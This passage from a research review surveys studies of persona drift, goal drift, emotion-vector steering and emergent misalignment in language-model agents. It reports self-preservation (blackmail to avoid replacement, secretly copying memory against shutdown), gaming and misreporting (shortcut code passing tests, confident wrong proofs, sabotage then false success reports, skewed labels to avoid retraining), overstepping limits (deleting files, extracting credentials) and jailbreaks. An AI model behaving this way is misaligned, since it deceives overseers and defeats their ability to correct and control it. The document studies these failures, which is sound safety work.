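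This counts against simple accumulation, in which the latest message should predict the change in position well. It roughly fits the latest message mostly setting the position. The change would then also depend on the previous message, and because successive messages tend to be similar, the latest one alone would predict little of the change.

But the researchers note that the user's messages also depend on the conversation, which weakens this conclusion. A user who writes at turn twelve that the model is the only one who understands them may be responding to eleven sympathetic replies. Drift could therefore accumulate through the exchange even if the model responds mainly to the latest message. A cleaner test would be to paste the twelfth message into a new conversation, or ask a coding question at the end of the old one, and see where the next reply falls.

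One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes close to the second version. A user jailbroke Qwen into playing an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and its projection dropped. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research shares, and the projection climbed back into the Assistant's range with the jailbreak still in the context. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. It's a single conversation, but it shows that drift can reverse without anyone clearing the session, and that returning to the normal range didn't fully restore normal behaviour.

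Other researchers have found conversations levelling off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied what they call context drift, in which a model loses hold of the user's goal or instructions. They measured how far a model's probabilities for each next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they gave the same conversation and the original goal. Call this difference D. In their account, D changes from turn to turn through a systematic tendency, some random noise and the effect of any reminders. To estimate the tendency they fitted a line:

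change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, D tends to shrink when it is above D* = −a/b and grow when it is below. With a = 8 and b = −0.4, for example, D* is 20. The expected change in D is −2 at D = 25, zero at D = 20, and +2 at D = 15.

In conversations of about ten turns, divergence stayed within a limited range for all three open models tested. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the level where divergence settled, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, though in some cases it rose again afterwards.

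These results are evidence against runaway drift over short conversations, but weaker evidence for a force that pulls the model back. Readings that merely scatter around a fixed average also give a negative b, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. Dongre and colleagues' more realistic test used τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations, and measured the models playing the customers, not the agents serving them.

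Where a conversation settles seems to depend on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model talked to each other, their replies ended in a region typical of that model, which the researchers call an attractor, whatever the topic. The attractors persisted when the models had no assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

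Ko and Geiping paired different models in conversation and scored each model's final reply on a scale from 0, where the model ends up when talking to itself, to 1, where its partner ends up when talking to itself. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67, closer to its partners' endpoint than its own, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.27. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. These measurements concern the text of the replies, so they don't show movement along the Assistant Axis or any increase in harm. But they suggest that an agent talking mostly to other agents may drift differently depending on which ones they are.

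### From drift to harmful answers

A model's poetic style matters little to an overseer unless the model is also more dangerous. Lu and colleagues tested whether it is by combining the 275 character instructions with 10 unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns at varying distances from the Assistant. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack, and had a language model judge the answers. This gave about 1.2 million second turns for each model.

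Openings further from the Assistant led to more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. The squared correlations mean that position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Harm was very rare after openings at the Assistant end, but ranged from very little to a lot after openings at the far end.

Part of that spread depends on which character the model adopts. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes it possible, but not certain, that the model will take on harmful traits. An overseer who sees a low projection can therefore infer that the usual character may be absent, but not which character has replaced it.

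In this experiment, an instruction gave the model a persona before a user asked for something harmful. The results are therefore evidence about compliance by a model playing an assigned persona, and weaker evidence about what a model does after drifting on its own. The case studies are closer to that kind of drift. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, it was calling the user a pioneer. In another, Llama presented itself as a companion to a distressed user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The projection fell over the course of both conversations.

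These serious failures happened without a jailbreak. But they come from a handful of selected conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how often drift ends this way. The falling projection also doesn't show that the change of persona caused the bad advice, since increasingly desperate messages might lower the projection and, separately, be hard for the model to answer well. A better test is to keep the user's messages the same while preventing the projection from falling.

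### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues did this with a method called activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a chosen threshold. The formula for one layer is:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5, the activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3, which is 2 below the threshold, so the formula adds 2v, or (1.2, 1.6). The new activation is (6.2, 1.6), which has a projection of 5. The activation (4, 7) has a projection of 8, which is above the threshold, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

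The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the network. Capping only one layer had too little effect to be useful. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections from their collection of role-playing and default answers, which was close to the Assistant's average. Because the threshold is so close to the average, capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly, along with the ones that have drifted.

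On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the figure as roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped Qwen hedged about its consciousness, and the capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These changes make it more likely that the drift contributed to the original answers.

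If a jailbreak succeeds 80% of the time, a 60% reduction still leaves it succeeding 32% of the time. The same models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the questions when asked without a jailbreak. The researchers chose the best settings by comparing results on these jailbreaks and on capability tests, so the benefit might be smaller on a new set of prompts. Capping requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have, and Lu and colleagues say that how to build it into a working product is still an open problem.

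Capping also makes sense only if the default Assistant is the character to preserve. It might have helped the late-session agent, if that agent's false report came from drift, but it would not help with the low-rate agent, which misreports tests while speaking as the ordinary Assistant.

### How earlier answers select a persona

A model's own earlier replies can also influence which persona it continues as. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* isolates this effect with nonsensical but innocuous questions that each have two possible answers. The contexts contained the same questions and differed only in the answers, which came from different personas. Models then answered safety-related questions in line with the persona these answers implied, even though the answers were unrelated in meaning to the harmful behaviour.

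One answer carries at most one bit of information about the persona behind it, but many answers can add up, as the ten mildly revealing replies did in the earlier example of the reckless character. A transcript could therefore shift a model's persona without containing any sentence a reviewer would find suspicious. Because the experimenters chose the answers for the information they carried, the experiment does not show how often ordinary transcripts have this effect.

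More obviously bad examples can also cause drift. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after reading enough narrow bad examples in their context. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour, but it needs no training.

Prompting a temporary persona seems to work differently from training a lasting disposition. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on bad examples behaved worst on questions whose activations in the original model had been close to those of the training data, and less badly on more distant ones (an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data). When the researchers prompted a model to play an evil persona, distance made no such difference.

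A model prompted to play a villain seems about as harmful on one subject as on another, while a model trained to be harmful does most of its harm on subjects and in formats close to those of its training. Li and colleagues used instructions to adopt a persona, so their comparison doesn't show which pattern a context full of examples of bad behavior would produce. Plotting harm against distance from the subjects and formats of those examples could show this.

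### Drift in agents that use tools

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat. Lu and colleagues tested models without tools, and even the coding conversations only involved talking about code. They measured harm through judgements of written answers, so their results don't show whether a drifted agent is more likely to delete files or exceed its permissions.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of persona drift in real working sessions. It uses 57 sessions donated by users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The researchers copied a session's context at several points, added a question such as which programming language the model liked best, and discarded the copy after the answer so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A language model scored each answer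 from 0 to 3 for how closely the answer matched the Assistant's usual manner.

In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.3 points lower after real work than after filler. In a typical change, a model went from disclaiming any preferences to naming Python as one. Among models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted.

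This does not necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps a model in its default persona, because the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues scored the manner of an answer, and steering along the one activation axis they tried did not reproduce the change. The size of the change also depended heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, while five judges together put it near zero. The five disagreed about the gap's direction but mostly agreed on which models shifted more.

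The shift was already present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through a session, and declined slightly afterwards. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. The shift therefore seems to be a response to the kind of material in the context, with little sign that it accumulates over thousands of steps. Compaction, in which the software replaces old context with a summary, changed the score by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 instances, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a compacted session will behave like a new one.

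Ding and colleagues found that drift had some practical drawbacks when no tools were involved, such as longer answers and broken formatting rules. They did not find that drift made the agents' next tool calls worse, and they did not measure harmful actions. A change in manner, such as a model saying it likes Python, is very different from a harmful action such as sabotaging a repository.

Goal drift is closer to harmful action because it shows in what an agent does. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with tools for buying and selling shares. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pressed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. The researchers compared the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited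 the assigned goal with and without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2.

When the prompt stated the goal only once, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. An emphatic instruction to ignore everything else nearly eliminated drift under this kind of pressure. It was less effective when the agent had first spent a long time on a temporary goal and then had to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly switched back even after more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 rounds of trading. Agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong ones.

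To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the long first phase with one repeated token, which kept the goal just as far back in the context. Drift mostly fell. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour more than losing track of a distant instruction. They call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

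Newer models drift less, but they can still continue drift that another model began. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift in the newer models over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the same direction, and some named the correct goal but didn't sell the shares that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings.

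An agent's own earlier actions can have the same effect. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal. Unclear instructions may explain some failures, because a more explicit prompt reduced drift in certain models, most of all GPT-5-mini.

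Neither study of the fund measured personas, so an agent may have bought the wrong shares while otherwise keeping the ordinary Assistant persona. An agent that ignores its operator's stated goal still breaks the limits set for it, and here the cause was in the context. Replacing the model doesn't remove that cause if the new model is given the same transcript.

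## Passing internal states under task pressure

An agent can also behave worse at one point in a session than at another while remaining the ordinary Assistant. Similarly, an accountant who would have looked up a figure in the morning might invent one ten minutes before a deadline. A model whose persona changes writes as somebody else, such as a demon or a software developer named Alex Carter, whereas a model whose state alone changes keeps the Assistant's name, job and manner but acts as a desperate or frustrated person might.

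The late-session agent could have misreported its tests whether or not it was still the Assistant. If it was, its position on the Assistant Axis might have looked normal throughout, and capping activations along that axis might have had no effect. Detecting a passing internal state requires a direction in the model's activations that represents the state itself. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues are the best-studied candidates.

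### What the emotion vectors measure

Sofroniew and colleagues derived the 171 vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms. They averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. Most of their readings come from a layer about two-thirds through the model.

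The vectors passed several checks. Across a large collection of unrelated documents, each was most active on passages expressing its emotion. They also detected emotions that a message implied without naming, such as desperation in a message from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The vectors' two main dimensions roughly matched pleasantness and intensity, correlating at 0.81 and 0.66 with people's ratings of 45 emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues call this unsurprising, since simple word statistics might show a similar structure.

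*World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds to that doubt. A story written without the word "desperate" still contains the words that usually appear near it. In one of the "desperate" stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Averaged word vectors, which involve no language model, distinguished 27 emotions in a labelled collection of texts with an average score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

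The vectors' success on emotional passages is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. The painkiller test is better evidence because only the dose changed. The steering results are also better evidence, since a comparison with word statistics doesn't apply to them.

"Desperate" here is the name of a direction in the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that these directions influence and that resembles the behaviour of a person feeling an emotion. They say that functional emotions don't imply that the model has any subjective experience. An overseer can use readings of these directions without settling whether it does.

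### Blackmail in a simulated office

In one of the two case studies of harmful action, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model could therefore threaten to expose him.

The "desperate" reading first rises while the model reads emails in which the officer begs a colleague to keep quiet, and at this point it reflects the officer's situation. It rises again as the model writes its own response, and peaks when the model reasons that "only 7 minutes remain" and decides on blackmail. The reading returns to normal when the model goes back to sending routine emails.

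Sofroniew and colleagues ran this experiment on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

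Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail. Under strong steering, blackmail fell because the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, a different harmful action that destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because this made the model less hesitant.

Together, the readings and the steering are decent evidence that the state contributed to the act. The reading rose just before the decision, and steering the state changed the rate of blackmail while the emails stayed the same. But the model was playing a character whose name and job the experimenters supplied, so the coding experiment is a better example of a state within the default persona.

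### Cheating on tasks that cannot be solved

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and it used this to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong answers on lists without that property.

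The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. An overseer who looked only at the end of the session would find a normal reading even though the function was still broken.

Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating over a set of such tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. When "calm" was subtracted, the model wrote outbursts in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An internal state can therefore cause an action without showing in the text. These composed examples came from steering, so they don't show how often an unsteered model cheats this way.

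Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, showed a similar pattern. Its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes an attempt to prove an inequality that was impossible to prove as stated. The "desperate" reading rose as the model repeatedly failed, and stayed high after the model claimed to give up but kept trying. The reading dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model then went over this approach 56 times, and the reading jumped again when the model briefly doubted the approach would work. The final proof, which the model presented confidently, was wrong.

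In another transcript, a tool for running commands returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked within the first dozen or so commands, while the "desperate" reading rose gradually. The model tried to get results out through file names and network queries, and it labelled one piece of code a desperate hack, so in this case its wording matched the reading. Anthropic reports that such readings preceded cheating in some cases, but two example transcripts aren't enough to establish how often cheating follows.

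### A local reading with a lasting cause

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of persistent activity that could store a mood that builds up in the Assistant and takes time to wear off. The vectors represent the emotion relevant to the phrase the model is reading or about to write. While the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and they may shift back to the Assistant's situation when the story ends.

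One test used messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would have, such as one from a cheerful user who plans to drive through the night without sleep. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

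Earlier text still has an effect through attention, which lets a layer draw on its activations for earlier tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions of a message about a married couple planning an anniversary party, one in which things had been really good lately and one in which they had been really hard. The sentence about the party was the same in both, and early layers processed it almost identically. In late layers, the "happy" reading differed between the versions throughout that sentence, and the difference was very pronounced just before the reply.

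Suppose the late-session agent's "desperate" reading is 8 when it reads the twelfth failed test and 1 when it then lists the files in a directory. If the model stored a mood, the reading would have stayed high during the listing. But the model can still attend to all twelve failures, so the reading can return to 8 when the agent next has to tell the user how the repair went.

"Transient" therefore describes what the state depends on rather than how long it lasts. Leaving the agent idle overnight wouldn't help, because it would resume with the same context. A low reading of the state at one moment doesn't show that the danger has passed if the failures are still in its context.

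A state can also end while its cause is still in the context, as it did when Alex returned to routine emails. Something similar happens in answer thrashing, Anthropic's term for a rare fault in which a model repeatedly tries to write one word and produces another. Anthropic averaged readings over 40 examples from Claude Mythos Preview. The readings for "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong word, stayed high until the model recovered, then returned to their usual level, although the failed attempts were still in its context.

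The tendency to respond to failure in this way is a property of the model's weights. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited its emotion vectors from pre-training, and post-training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Further training could therefore make a harmful state less common.

### When calm makes an agent more destructive

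A calm agent is not necessarily a safe one. Anthropic collected real sessions in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had taken a destructive action without proper authorisation, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut each session off just before the action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

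Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards frustration and paranoia made them less common. In unsteered sessions, positive emotions were likewise more active, and negative ones less active, in the steps before a destructive action than at similar points where the model had stopped to think.

The amount of deliberation seems to explain the difference. Negative emotions and directions for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made the model more likely to reason before its next step, and reasoning made destructive actions less likely. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately. On an impossible programming task, by contrast, the model has already thought at length, and the danger is that it settles for a dishonest solution.

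The two sets of results come from different models and emotion words, so they don't directly contradict each other. But together they rule out the simple claim that negative emotion leads to harm. The results on destructive actions are closer to ordinary use because the contexts came from Anthropic staff at work, although the researchers chose those contexts because they had ended badly.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength and on the setting. In one Claude Code session, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign code. The user replied, "But you did it before!", and the model tried to extract credentials from the memory of its supervising program. Moderate steering towards a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. Anthropic found that in some other settings the same kind of steering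 increased misconduct at moderate strengths and suppressed it only at high ones.

### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

The office scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. The term describes an agent that pursues its own motivation against the instructions of the people it works for. The experiments varied whether the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company intended to replace the agent.

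*I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises results showing that, in many cases, the agent defended its earlier goal against the company or a possible replacement, sometimes through blackmail. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was locked in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the agent often failed to report the emergency.

A goal conflict and a threat of replacement could lead to harm in different ways. An agent with a conflicting goal might work out that blackmail serves that goal, without any emotional state. A threat of replacement with seven minutes left is more like situations that make people desperate. The steering results suggest that an emotional state contributed to the blackmail, but they don't show that the agent would have behaved well without one.

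Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs on this test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came largely from pre-training. The safety training of the time was mostly chat without tools, and it failed to discourage the behaviour in agents.

The behaviour was easier to fix on the test than in general. Training on examples of the model behaving well in scenarios very similar to the test reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting those responses to include ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, and this training also improved behaviour on a broader assessment.

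Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment because it believes the experiment will remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overrules the agent and restricts where it can post.

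Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a file with zeros so that the training had no real effect, then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered openly.

This is a conflict over goals with no threat to the agent, and Gemini reasoned methodically. It noted that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. Threats of shutdown also affected behavior. In one simulation, Gemini was instructed to accept shutdown gracefully but copied its memory files to a public site. When the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy. Lynch and colleagues based their account on transcripts, and calm reasoning in a transcript can't rule out an internal state like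 the one steering produced in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether contrived scenarios predict behaviour in use

Critics can fairly object that these experiments resemble thrillers. The experimenters put a secret in the inbox, connect it to the person making the decision, and give the agent a few minutes to act. A language model learns to continue stories, and in most stories characters use a secret introduced this way. On this view, the blackmail reflects the plot and is weak evidence of what an agent would do at a real company. The 2025 study itself called the scenario with the trapped executive "highly improbable".

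Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Suspicion of a test had apparently been improving its behaviour, whereas if the model misbehaved because it recognised a piece of fiction, making it less aware of the test should reduce the misbehaviour. The suppression might also have disturbed something else, such as general caution.

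Gemini's results are less clear. In 12 of 20 runs, it mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much in so few runs, but Gemini clearly didn't need to mention a test to commit covert sabotage.

The objection also applies to good results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate through training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but Anthropic reports that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A perfect score on a well-known scenario may therefore be as poor a guide to behavior in ordinary use as a terrible one.

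Less dramatic experiments avoid part of the problem. Lynch and colleagues had models label transcripts according to whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds every time, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that they would train against the "compliant" label instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

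The experiment involved no affair or deadline, and the transcripts were the same in both conditions, but the model's answer changed with the stated use of the label. This is good evidence that a goal conflict can cause misconduct without a dramatic plot. However, the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, and a stricter definition of compliance reduced the 85.6% figure to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

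At least one case of coercion by an agent has also occurred outside a laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The public post provides no information about the activations behind this behaviour.

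The objection is strongest against using these rates as forecasts. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against reading the rates as a ranking. Even an accurate rate describes only the context where it was measured. Suppose a situation like Alex's arises in one session in a million and leads to blackmail 22% of the time, while one session in a hundred contains an impossible coding task and 5% of those lead to cheating. A million sessions would then produce an average of 0.22 cases of blackmail and 500 cases of cheating.

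## Persona features strengthened by training

A harmful tendency can also be in an agent's weights before a session begins, even if nobody meant to put it there. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example by accident in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect is named after their paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

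Clearing the context does not weaken persona features that training has strengthened. Whether the model has a standing disposition depends on how many ordinary contexts bring out harmful behavior, and researchers disagree about how many do. They also disagree about whether the training selects a harmful character or damages the model's ability to portray characters.

### From bad advice to bank robbery

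Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. A copy's misalignment score was the share of its answers that another model judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

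Training on every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the copy trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training.

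Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Part of that gap may exist because the models trained on absurd advice gave more satirical answers, which the scoring excluded as incoherent. Even so, a developer who skims a data set for shocking examples could easily approve one that causes emergent misalignment.

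Training can also cause broad misalignment without written examples. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and conveys far less about how to misbehave than thousands of written replies do. The researchers suggest that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

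The retrained o3-mini's reasoning hints at what that representation might be. Before the training, the model often wrote that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (Do Anything Now, from a well-known jailbreak). Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what causes its answers, and GPT-4o writes none, so the researchers also examined activations.

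### Finding the toxic persona

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pre-training text. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million directions, which OpenAI calls latents, and used at most 64 of them to reconstruct each token's activation.

They then ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on wrong answers, and measured how much each latent's average activation increased. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned copies, ranked the latents by the result, and kept roughly the top 1,000 as candidates.

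A latent can become more active without affecting the answers, so the researchers tested each candidate by steering. They added its direction to the original GPT-4o and adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned copies made them behave better.

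The latent with the strongest effect was number 10, so numbered because its activation had the tenth-largest increase. None of the nine latents with larger increases made the final ten, which shows that the size of the increase is a poor indicator of a latent's effect on behaviour.

To interpret latent 10, the researchers looked for the texts that activated it most. On web pages, these were usually quotations from characters whom the surrounding text showed to be morally dubious. One was a wartime transcript in which a German pilot jokes about firing on a crowd at a market. In chats, the latent was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without limits. It stayed active over long stretches of text and didn't depend on particular words. Wang and colleagues therefore call it a persona feature, a direction that corresponds to a type of character,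 and name it the "toxic persona".

Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or mocking remarks in fiction. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering it towards a latent for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. No single latent matched the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned copy. Subtracting latent 10 removed nearly all the misbehaviour from the copy trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. The toxic persona is thus the largest of several contributors to the misbehaviour.

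Fine-tuning that causes misalignment also weakens some features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the latents whose activation had fallen most. The latent with the largest drop responds to practical, explanatory writing, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the Assistant's reply. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned copy of the model without making the answers incoherent. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective and the toxic persona as a driver of misalignment.

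Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in several models newer than GPT-4o and o3-mini, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3.1, although some datasets don't produce it in some model families. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on insecure code causes it in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families only in the versions specialised for programming.

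### Villains in the pre-training text

To explain their results, Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training gives the model many characters, some of them harmful. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes a harmful character more likely, because such a character would have given those answers. That character has other bad traits, so the model also behaves badly on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. This argument applies the persona selection model to bad data, and each part of it can be tested.

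The claim that the characters predate fine-tuning has the best support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis in four open models, the largest being Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17% to 35% of its replies to open-ended questions misaligned. They then compared each fine-tuned model with a copy trained on good answers from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. The harmful training had made features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation more active. It had also weakened features for refusing and for being an assistant, in line with OpenAI's later result.

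Steering an aligned Gemma 3 model with one feature, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had never exceeded 35%. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by hand could cause misalignment, but features picked at random from the same rankings almost never did. Strong steering therefore needs a suitable direction to cause misalignment, but the aligned models needed no training on harmful answers to respond to it.

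To see what text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues measured 23 of them on one million web documents. The documents with the highest readings included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so the documents came from an open collection that probably resembles it. A high reading shows that a feature responds to such text now, but not that the model learned the feature from it.

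Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. They removed web clutter, added a suitable user question to each document and put the text in the Assistant's reply. This never made more than 4.6% of answers misaligned, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and under 10% were incoherent. When the new questions and answers were inspired by random documents instead, 4.0% of its answers were misaligned.

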